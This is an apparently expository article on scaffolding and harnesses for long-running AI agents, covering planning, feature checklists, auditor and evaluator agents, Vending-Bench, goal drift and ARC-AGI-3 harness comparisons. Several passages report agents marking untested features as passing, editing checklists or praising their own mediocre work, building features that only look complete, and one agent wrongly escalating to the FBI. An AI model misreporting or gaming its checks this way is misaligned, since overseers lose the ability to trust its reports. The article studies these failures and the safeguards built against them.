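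Models that reason can also carry out a much longer plan in one go. The researchers gave them many words at once and measured how many they could add with at least 80% accuracy. The maximum was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six.

These figures suggest that simple lapses of this kind explain little of the failure in the office tasks. If Claude Sonnet 4's errors are equally likely at every step, 80% accuracy over 432 steps means about 99.95% per step, and more than 99% over the 12 steps that an average customer-service task takes a person. Yet the newer Sonnet 4.5 failed on 44% of those tasks even with a plan. Carrying out a plan in an office must require abilities that keeping a running total does not, such as interpreting an instruction, choosing the right value for a field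 and noticing that a record doesn't fit. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

The effect of task length supports the same conclusion. For the commercial models in EnterpriseOps-Gym, the average success rate falls from about 35% on 4-step tasks to just under 20% on 16-step tasks. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, a 35% success rate over 4 steps would imply 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, over 16. Much of the risk therefore seems to come from something other than the number of steps, such as whether the agent understands what the request and the policies require. This is only a rough check, because the longer tasks may differ in other ways too.

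Agents thus fail both at making plans and at carrying them out, and the share of each depends on the task and the model. The running-total task is designed so that every failure is one of execution. In the office tasks, supplying a plan prevents up to about half of Sonnet 4.5's failures, but some of that gain comes from facts in the plan.

### Do newer models still need the help?

Developers now train models to reason and work through long tasks, and one can argue that these models plan well enough without a planner in the harness. The best evidence comes from Corrêa and colleagues, whose models had no scaffolding beyond a prompt with two worked examples and a list of common mistakes. Gemini's later Pokémon runs are also consistent with this, although the model wrote a route-finding program that did some of the searching.

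In EnterpriseOps-Gym, Malay and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in the same harness with low, medium and high limits on its reasoning. Raising the limit from low to high increased its success rate from 9% to 41% on file-storage tasks and from 1% to 16% on customer-service tasks. These gains are larger than those Sonnet 4.5 got from writing a plan first, although the two models differ. In IT service, however, GPT-OSS improved only from 1% to 6%, with no gain between medium and high.

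Newer models do better on the benchmark but have not mastered it. The testing company Artificial Analysis reran most of the tasks in its own harness. In its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), published in July, Claude Fable 5 came first with 51%. It passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counts as failed if the model misses even one. A later edition of the leaderboard, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, includes GPT-6.2 Astra, and the top score is still 51.1%.

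Errors in the benchmark probably cause some of the remaining failures. *Learning by Doing* (2026) reports that correcting such errors raised scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points. We can't tell how many of the other failures a better plan would prevent, because these later tests didn't include human plans. Running Fable 5 with and without human plans would show whether the gap that remained with Sonnet 4.5 has closed.

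Planning also includes recognising that no plan will work. The breadth-first search does this automatically, within the limits of its map, when it runs out of squares. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 30 tasks that are impossible because a tool is missing, a policy forbids the action or a person is unavailable, and the agent should decline them without changing anything. The best result in the original test was 53.9%, from GPT-5.2 with little reasoning, which completed only 22% of tasks overall. An agent that gives up easily will do well on impossible tasks, so this score may overstate how often the model recognised that a task was impossible.

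## Can scaffolding keep an agent on its goal?

An agent with a good plan can still stop before it reaches the goal, or keep working long after its actions no longer help. Goal tracking is easiest when someone can divide the goal into parts and test each one, so software with a written specification is the best case for scaffolding.

### Two hundred features marked as failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) uses the example of asking an agent to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Claude Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a professional-quality site from such a short request.

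The agent failed in two main ways. Early in a project, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later, a new session would see that a good deal already worked and declare the job done. It could read all the existing code but had no record of what was still missing.

Anthropic's harness therefore gives the first session a different job from the others.

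1. An initialising agent expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 for the chat website. Each entry has a description, a series of steps for testing the feature, and a field called "passes", which starts as false.
2. The same agent writes a start-up script and a progress file, and saves a first version of the project in Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files.
3. Each later session reads the progress file and the Git history, starts the website and tests its basic functions, in case the previous session left something broken.
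4. It chooses the most important unfinished feature and works on that one alone.
5. After testing the feature, it changes "passes" to true, saves the new version in Git and updates the progress file.

The two "agents" use the same model, tools and standing instructions, and differ only in their first prompt.

Each entry in the list contains everything needed to track one feature: what the user wants, whether it works, and how to check. With this list, a session can mistake a partly working project for a finished one only if it ignores the entries still marked false.

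An agent could also make the list look finished by editing it instead of doing the work. Anthropic told the agent to change only the "passes" field and strongly warned it against deleting or rewriting tests. It also stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to make improper changes to JSON than to ordinary formatted text. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format only makes such edits less likely.

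The larger weakness is that the agent judges its own work. Claude tended to record features as complete without testing them properly. It might check a piece of code or send a request to the server, but miss that the feature didn't work for someone using the website. Anthropic reports a dramatic improvement after giving Claude a tool for operating a browser. But the tool couldn't show Claude the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. Anthropic gives no success rates with and without the harness, so we can't tell how large any of these improvements were.

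A feature list can also preserve a bad decision. Wilson, who works at Anthropic, says the initialising agent could write out hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out its design mistakes.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published a second harness, which separates doing the work from grading it. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) explains that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The harness divides the job among three agents, each with its own context.

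The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Rajasekaran told it to describe the product and leave out most technical details, because a wrong detail would spread to everything built on it. The generator writes the software one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator opens the running program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades the result. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a description of the faults.

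Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it. The evaluator can object if the proposal is too modest or misses part of the specification. They exchange files until they agree on what "done" means, and the generator writes no code before then.

For one sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on 27 criteria. One required a drawing tool to fill a rectangle when the user dragged the mouse across it. The evaluator tried this and found that the tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended. It traced the fault to a function that existed but that the program didn't call properly. With a complaint this specific, the generator knows what to repair.

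The evaluator doesn't receive the generator's reasoning. Prabaker says the team tried including it but preferred a structured handover, since critics in general can pick up a generator's mistaken confidence by reading its reasoning.

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent, using Opus 4.5 for both. He asked for a program that would let people design and play simple two-dimensional games.

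| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the keyboard, and nothing on the screen showed why. With the full harness, the planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and Rajasekaran could play the resulting game. It still had faults, including a wall too high for his character to jump over.

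The evaluator was a poor tester at first. In early runs, it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested the obvious functions and neglected unusual cases. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. The evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the program that it hadn't explored thoroughly.

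The comparison has only one run on each side, and Rajasekaran judged both results himself. He had also tuned the evaluator to agree with him, which would favour the harness wherever his taste differed from other people's. This hardly matters when a game doesn't respond to the keyboard, but it matters more for his remarks about polish and layout.

The harness also spent 22 times as much money and worked from a much longer specification, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. To find out, one could give a single agent the planner's specification and send it back to work until it had spent $200. The single agent in this test presumably stopped after 20 minutes because it thought the program was finished, so telling it to test the program again might have produced part of the improvement.

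### What newer models made unnecessary

Anthropic's earlier harness relied on context resets, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as its context window filled up, which the company calls context anxiety. Compaction wasn't enough to stop this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Resets worked, but they made the harness slower, more complicated and more expensive to run.

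The habit had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5, so Rajasekaran removed the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic later described the resets as "dead weight". In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson placed the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but both of Anthropic's written accounts date it to Opus 4.5. All three accounts are based on what developers noticed in their own runs.

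Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the rest. His first attempt removed too much at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He started again and took out one part at a time.

When Opus 4.6 became available, he removed the sprints. The generator then worked for more than two hours without anyone dividing up the job, and the evaluator checked the program after each complete build. He kept the planner because without it the generator began coding immediately and produced a program with fewer features.

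He tested this simpler harness by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
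| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two further builds that acted on the evaluator's criticism cost $42.77, or 34%, about four times as much as the evaluations.

After the first build, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag pieces of music along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. The specification required both. After the second build, it found a record button that changed its appearance when pressed but didn't record anything. The generator had the specification throughout, so a missing goal can't explain these gaps. It built things that looked like the required features but left them incomplete.

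Because Claude can't hear, the evaluator could confirm that the program placed a melody and a drum track, but not whether they sounded good. Prabaker and Wilson report that listeners thought the program was well developed but the music was poor.

The simpler harness cost less than the one that built the game program, but the two requests were different, so this isn't evidence that simplifying saved money. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost on tasks at the edge of what the model can do alone, and is wasted on easier ones. Wilson adds that the complete arrangement mainly suits new projects. An existing product has its own technology and conventions, which the evaluator would have to learn.

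### Recording only what an auditor has confirmed

In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar division of labour on benchmarks, which use a fixed scoring procedure instead of the developer's opinion. They work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models they used.

The harness keeps a written record called the task state. It lists the requirements of the task, the files and other outputs produced so far, and facts about the environment that later steps will need. Each entry is marked completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, with a reference to the evidence for that status. Work proceeds in rounds.

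1. A manager compares the task state with the original request and chooses one subtask. It writes down the subtask's goal, the criteria for accepting it and any limits on how to do it.
2. An executor carries out the subtask with a fresh context. This is an ordinary agent such as Claude Code. When it finishes, the harness deletes its history and passes on only a short report.
3. An auditor, also with a fresh context, inspects the files or the screen. It can read the executor's report, but it has to find its own evidence, and the harness forbids it to change anything relevant to the task.
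4. The manager updates the task state from the audit. It then chooses another subtask, asks the user for help, or ends the run because the task is complete or can't go any further.

The manager has no tools for looking at the environment, so it can't decide that something is finished after a quick look at a promising result. The executor can't mark an entry as completed either. A rule like this could have kept the false "cleared" entry out of Claude's list of goals in Pokémon if the auditor had checked where the character was.

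Ma and colleagues ran Claude Code alone and then inside this harness on two benchmarks, with Qwen 3.7-Plus in every role. WeaveBench has 114 tasks that combine a command line with ordinary desktop programs, while Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses only a command line.

| Benchmark | Claude Code alone | Claude Code in the harness | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
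| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |

The difference on WeaveBench is 33 tasks, far more than chance would explain. Some of it could come from the additional tokens, since an agent that works longer has more opportunities to succeed. Additional tokens can't explain the harness's smaller gain on Terminal-Bench, where it used fewer.

On six of WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, Claude Code alone scored 0.04 or less, and the harness raised these scores to between 0.30 and 0.92. On the other 11, the average rose only from 0.81 to 0.82, and six scores fell. The harness thus mainly helped where the agent alone had almost completely failed. But an agent that did very badly once would often do better on a second try, so a useful control would be a harness that only restarts the agent and uses the same number of tokens.

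One of the collapsed runs in another category involved Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. Claude Code identified that a window had stopped responding, but it kept returning to that window for more than 400 steps and never collected the rest of the required evidence. In the harness, the manager recorded the failed attempt and the missing evidence. Later executors, which had no history of the repeated attempts, went straight to what was missing. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

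In another task, the agent had to repair a spreadsheet formula and document the errors before and after the repair. Claude Code made the repair, which destroys the evidence of the original errors, before it had finished documenting them. The manager in the harness listed the missing documentation as pending, so the next executor completed it first, and the score rose from 0.45 to 0.87. Ma and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how their design can help, so the cases don't show how often it does.

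The harness adds a written task state, fresh contexts and an independent check all at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them produced the gain. The auditor used 19% of the tokens on WeaveBench and 38% on Terminal-Bench, while the manager used only 3% and 8%. If the written state produced most of the gain, builders could get much of the benefit with a small part of the extra tokens.

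Performance on some short analytical tasks in Terminal-Bench improved little or got worse. These tasks are hard because of a single step, such as designing an algorithm, and an auditor may be unable to supply the right answer even when it can reject a wrong one.

### When the goal has no checklist

Many goals don't come with a specification. Rajasekaran first developed his evaluator for website design, where nobody can write a test for beauty, so he used four criteria instead: whether the design was coherent, original, technically sound in its details, and usable. He gave more weight to the first two because Claude already did well on the others, and he showed the evaluator examples he had scored himself.

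The generator then went through 5 to 15 rounds of criticism for each website. After every round, it had to decide whether to refine the current design or try something else. For a fictional Dutch art museum, it spent nine rounds on a polished dark page. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors move through using its doors. Prabaker says the agents in these experiments abandoned a lot of work surprisingly readily when their scores stopped improving.

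So an agent can respond to signs that its approach no longer serves the goal, at least when somebody supplies a score and tells it to reconsider. But the score is only a proxy for the goal, so an agent can follow its criteria and still move away from what the user would have chosen. Scores generally rose from round to round, yet Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. He also noticed that a phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look.

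### Running a vending machine for months

A business seems easier to score because one can count its money. But an agent can't tell from the total what to do next, and a bad decision may not affect the total for weeks. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested how agents cope with this by having them run a simulated vending machine.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order products by email, have a sub-agent stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. None of these jobs is hard. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but in most runs the model can read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history.

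To make up for this, the agent has three kinds of storage with no set size limit. A notepad holds free text. A key-value store holds items under exact names, so an agent could save a delivery date under "cola order" and look it up later. A vector database finds notes by cosine similarity.

The researchers ran each model five times. The final score is the sum of the agent's cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock, valued at what the agent paid for it. The table shows some of the results.

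| Who ran the machine | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person, working for five hours | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. The way the runs failed is more informative. The best model beat the human on average, but some of its runs ended below the starting balance. The human result comes from a single run, so it can't show how much people's results would vary.

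Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its instructions for restocking the machine failed. Waiting for the email that the simulation sends when products are ready to stock would have solved the problem, but the model concluded that the system was broken. It also got the rules wrong, concluding that it would lose after ten days without sales rather than after failing to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

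Claude then searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that it was closing the business. The $2 daily fee continued, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but Claude treated the charge as improper and tried to contact the FBI.

o3-mini's failures could be quieter. For long periods it simply moved on to the next day, without restocking the machine or writing to suppliers, while the fee reduced its balance.

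Even in the most profitable run, when the machine ran low, Claude ordered more products instead of using the ones it already had in storage. Its stock kept growing, but the score partly hid this waste because unsold stock counted towards the agent's final worth. The run didn't end with more cash than the agent had started with, and only one of the ten runs by the two best models did.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when an agent failed and when its context window filled up. They take this as a sign that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns. But memory limits could still be a cause, because the harness keeps dropping the oldest text once the window is full, so an important fact can disappear at any later time.

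The way the agents used their storage better supports Backlund and Petersson's view. Claude wrote a long summary on its notepad every day, covering sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, and never read any of it back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing may have helped it think anyway. A larger notepad would have made no difference to an agent that never read its notes, and more storage wouldn't have corrected Claude's belief about the delivery either.

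Later benchmarks make the business harder to run and the results easier to interpret. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 covers a full simulated year, and in a version called Arena, several agents with their own machines compete. *AutoVend* tracks how well agents run individual sites over time, because a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Another recent benchmark, Business Arena, is meant to trace profits and losses to particular actions, which could have exposed the growing pile of unused stock.

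### Measuring drift

In Vending-Bench, it is hard to tell whether an agent has lost sight of its goal or is pursuing it badly. Arike and colleagues designed their investment-fund experiment to make this distinction. They define goal drift as a departure from how the same agent behaves under neutral conditions.

The neutral baseline matters because an agent can fall short of its goal without drifting. Suppose an agent whose goal is to reduce emissions puts only 90% of its money into clean companies when nothing distracts it, because it misjudges a few companies. If the share falls to 70% when other people in the simulation urge it to think about profit, the pressure accounts for 20 percentage points of the shortfall and ordinary error accounts for the other 10.

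The experiment tested whether agents drifted from their goal when they met competing goals in their environment, and after they had temporarily pursued profit. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when others pressured them, but some models drifted much more than others.

The researchers then varied the set-up to find out why agents drifted. They found evidence that agents become more likely to continue the pattern of their earlier actions as the context gets longer. If an agent has bought profitable oil companies 30 times, its context contains 30 examples of buying oil companies and a one-sentence instruction to do otherwise.

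*Inherited Goal Drift*, which builds on the same code, supports this explanation. The newer agents that drifted after receiving a weaker agent's history had the correct goal and had made none of the mistakes themselves, so the record of the weaker agent's actions was enough to make them drift.

The most obvious remedy is to repeat the goal. This should help an agent that has lost the goal from its context or stopped paying attention to it. In the customer-service test by Wu and colleagues, reminders at every step helped, though they contained facts and advice as well as the goal. But if the agent is copying its own past behaviour, a reminder leaves the bad examples in its context.

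Removing the examples, as LongHorizon-Harness does after every round, deals with the cause more directly, but a handover such as "continue buying as before" would carry the drift into the new context. To compare the remedies in the investment fund, one could repeat the goal in some runs, clear the old purchases from the history in others, and do both in a third group. If reminders worked as well as clearing the history, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

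### Storing the goal and noticing a departure from it

Anthropic's three-agent harness regularly puts the original specification back into the context of the generator and the evaluator. The generator still produced a record button that didn't record, and only an attempt to use the button revealed the problem. The specification was in the context, but no agent had yet checked the program against it.

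Scaffolding can store an agent's goal in a file and instruct the agent to read it. To notice that it has departed from the goal, the agent has to work out what it would see if its actions were serving the goal, compare that with what it does see, and treat any difference as a reason to doubt itself. Claude did none of this in Vending-Bench when it believed its business was closed but was still charged the daily fee. A closed business pays no fees, so each charge contradicted that belief, but Claude decided that the charge was wrong.

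A harness can make part of the comparison automatically if someone knows in advance what to compare. In the vending business, an ordinary program could raise an alarm after three days without a sale. That would have interrupted o3-mini's long periods of waiting and alerted Claude within days of its failed restocking. But the alarm wouldn't show whether the machine was empty, the prices were too high or a delivery was late. Claude already knew it wasn't selling anything, and needed to check whether its order had arrived.

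## How much of a result is due to the scaffolding, and does that share shrink as models improve?

A benchmark score depends on the model, the harness, the tasks and the scoring rule. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) writes this as τ ~ Run(M, H, E) and y = J(τ). Running model M with harness H in environment E produces a record τ, which the scoring rule J turns into a score y. To measure what the harness contributes, an experimenter has to change H and keep M, E and J fixed. Many published comparisons change two or three of the four at once.

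### Two models in two harnesses

Suppose a developer runs an older and a newer model on the same 100 tasks, once in a plain loop and once in a new harness. The scores below are invented.

| | Plain loop | New harness | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Newer model | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Gain from the newer model | 40 | 22 | |

The harness raised the older model's score by 20 points, from 30 to 50, but the newer model's by only 2, from 70 to 72. The average gain of 11 points is far from the gain for either model. Statisticians call the difference between the two gains an interaction, and here it is 2 − 20 = −18 points.

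The interaction also means the harness has no single share of the total improvement from 30 to 72. The harness adds 20 of the 42 points if the developer adopts it first and 2 if the developer switches models first. Averaging over the two orders gives the harness 11 points and the model 31, but that is a convention for dividing credit. For a developer deciding whether to use the harness with the newer model, the relevant figure is the 2-point gain.

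The answer also depends on how the gain is measured. A harness that raises one model's success rate from 40% to 70% and another's from 80% to 90% adds 30 points for the first and 10 for the second, but it halves the failure rate of both. Someone who looks only at points will conclude that the harness helps less as models improve.

### Extra attempts can look like a better harness

Harnesses also differ in how many attempts they make and how much feedback they get. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) held both roughly equal to study harness evolution, in which a model reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the harness's prompts, tools and memory. Every method had a budget of five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table averages the results of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini when the agents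 couldn't see the tests that decided whether they had succeeded.

| How the agent used its budget | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| One attempt in the original harness | 68.2% |
| Five separate attempts, from which the model picked one | 72.3% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% |
| Rewriting one harness for all the tasks | 67.4% |
| Rewriting the harness separately for each task | 71.8% |

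Simply trying five times did best on average. Rewriting the shared harness gained nothing overall, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

In a second experiment, the agents could use the tests as feedback. They passed 69.7% of the tasks in a single attempt with the evolved harness, compared with 67.6% with the original. When one success in five attempts was enough to pass a task, the rate was 79.0% for the attempts made during the evolution and 82.0% for five separate attempts in the original harness. A developer who compared 79.0% with 67.6% would credit the harness with a gain of 11 points, most of which came from making more attempts.

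Wang and colleagues then evolved a harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the other 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. One task out of 34 is worth about 3 points, so the test could have missed a small gain, but most of the earlier improvement evidently didn't carry over to new tasks. The original harness offered only a shell, and the researchers suggest a shell is enough for most of the tasks these models can solve. That would fit mini-SWE-agent's high scores on software tasks.

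A harness evolved on some tasks can also help with similar ones. In a preliminary experiment in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 revised the instructions and automatic checks in Claude Code for another model, LongCat-2.0. It did this over four rounds, using three system-optimisation tasks. Without further changes, the harness also helped on other system-optimisation tasks and with a new model, but not on unrelated kinds of task.

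### What GPT-6 Astra could remember in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by acting. If a typical person needs *h* actions to complete a level and a model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to 1.15. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

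Because the ratio of a person's actions to the model's is squared, a model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores only 25% for the level. Forgetting therefore lowers the score even if the model eventually solves the game. An agent that repeats old experiments and takes 30 actions where a person takes 20 scores 44%, and a harness that prevents those 10 extra actions raises the score to 100%.

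In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. For Astra, it preserves private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Both harnesses were tested on the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize sends to model providers for testing but doesn't publish.

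| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The usual headline compares scores of 62.7% and 99.9% from different levels of effort. At matched levels, the second harness added between 36 and 81 points to the same model on the same games. The gain shrinks steadily as effort increases from low, perhaps because a model that reasons more can reconstruct some of what it has lost or write better notes.

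Extra spending can't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every effort level, costing $17,332 compared with $26,098 at maximum effort. Chance may explain some of the smaller differences, since ARC Prize uses a single run per condition.

ARC Prize didn't test the two memory features separately. But Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. So keeping more of the conversation probably accounts for most of the gain at that setting.

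The scores in the second column are also so close to 100% that the differences depend almost entirely on the first column. If a later model scores 95% in the Standard harness, the Provider Adapter can add at most 5 points. Its measured contribution would shrink even if its memory features worked as well as before.

OpenAI had already run a similar test on an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and short notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output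 tokens.

Sol thus gained 25 points and Astra, at maximum effort, gained 36. Sol gained more in relative terms, because its score nearly tripled. The comparison is rough, because the two models played different sets of games and OpenAI ran the test of Sol itself. It still gives some idea of the result missing from a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra, the newer model, scored 55 points higher in that harness. To divide the credit properly between model and harness, ARC Prize would also have to run Sol in the Provider Adapter on the Semi-Private games.

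Which harness is fairer depends on what one wants to know. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its customers use. A person playing these games also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, so discarding the model's reasoning gives it a handicap that people don't have. ARC Prize wants the same set-up for all companies and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down.

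A common harness may still affect models differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had called Sol through an older interface that lacked some features. If it had, part of Sol's low score came from how the model was connected to the harness. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels them separately.

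### Checking a score of 99.95%

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, claims a much larger effect. It compares the toolkit's result using Claude Opus 5 with the model's verified score of 30.16% and attributes the difference to the harness.

The two scores come from different tests. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% at high reasoning effort on ARC Prize's own test. Strands mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set. ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the Semi-Private ones, so Strands didn't choose an easier set. But anyone can study the public games, play them repeatedly and adjust a harness to them. ARC Prize doesn't normally verify results of this kind.

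Opus 5 also had more tools in the Strands harness. It could search files and run shell commands and Python programs, while ARC Prize doesn't allow code by default. The agent wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Strands gave it the boards as text, but this was no special advantage because OpenAI's tests did too. Strands' description doesn't suggest that the agent received the rules. Strands doesn't state how many attempts it made, what limit it set on actions or how much reasoning effort it used.

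The harness is based on *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has a much better controlled evaluation. *PRO-LONG* compares an ordinary coding agent, which could run programs and write its own notes, with a version of the same agent. The only difference was a log in which the harness records every action, the agent's short plan and the resulting board. The agent can search this log with code, much as JAZ lets an agent search its history. Neither version received the rules, and each game allowed up to 500 actions.

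The log raised GPT-5.5's average score over five runs from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the gains ranged from 15.7 to 21.0 points. For estimating what a complete log adds to an agent that already has code, these figures are far better evidence than the 70-point gap Strands reported.

Fox and colleagues also removed parts of the system with GPT-5.5.

| Version of PRO-LONG | Score |
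|---|---|
| Agent can only read the log | 23.1% |
| It can also search for patterns in the text | 27.2% |
| It can also run Python | 38.3% |
| It can also write and edit files (full version) | 41.2% |
| Full version, with the agent's own files deleted after every call | 40.7% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with code but no log. The benefit came from having both the log and code, and the agent's own notes then added little. Without the log, deleting the agent's files lowered the score from 24.0% to 19.9%.

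In one game, where the player moves two blocks through a maze simultaneously, the agent with the log wrote a program that predicted the effect of each move and searched for a route. This agent scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without the log averaged 34.2%. Both agents did well on games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters.

If Fox and colleagues had reported only GPT-5.5's best result out of five runs on each game, its score would have been 60.1% instead of 41.2%. That 19-point increase is slightly larger than the increase from the log. A developer who compares their own best runs with somebody else's average can therefore report a large improvement even if their harness is useless.

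Fable 5 scored 94.6% in PRO-LONG with 2,000 actions instead of 500, so Strands' result is plausible. But that result doesn't show what Opus 5 would score in the same harness on games that nobody had seen. How well a hand-made harness works can depend heavily on whether the game is familiar. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with such a harness on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

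Gains from training on similar games can also be mistaken for a general improvement in the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks these results fit training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that they don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

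### PokéAgent

Unlike the public Pokémon runs, *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) sets every agent the same task: to get from the start of Pokémon Emerald to a win over the first gym leader, with 15 milestones along the way. The researchers describe each system by what it can see of the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets and any extra training of the model.

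Five models ran in the same harness, which had a route-finding program and sub-agents for battles, puzzles and checking objectives. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, finishing in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The average human took 1 hour 22 minutes.

All five models used the same harness, so these differences can't come from one model having better tools, though they may still reflect how well each model suits this harness. Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, so a single run per model could have given a misleading ranking.

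The researchers also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, coding agents that worked surprisingly well at first but lost coherence over thousands of decisions. In the 2025 competition that accompanied the benchmark, no leading model made more than trivial progress without an elaborate harness. That finding already seems dated because Fable 5 later completed FireRed from screenshots, though the games and measures differ.

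### Agents that build their own harness

A developer can also let the agent write its own harness while it plays. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tests a method called AutoEvolve. The agent starts without the expert-built harness and adds skills, tools and sub-agents without restarting after each change.

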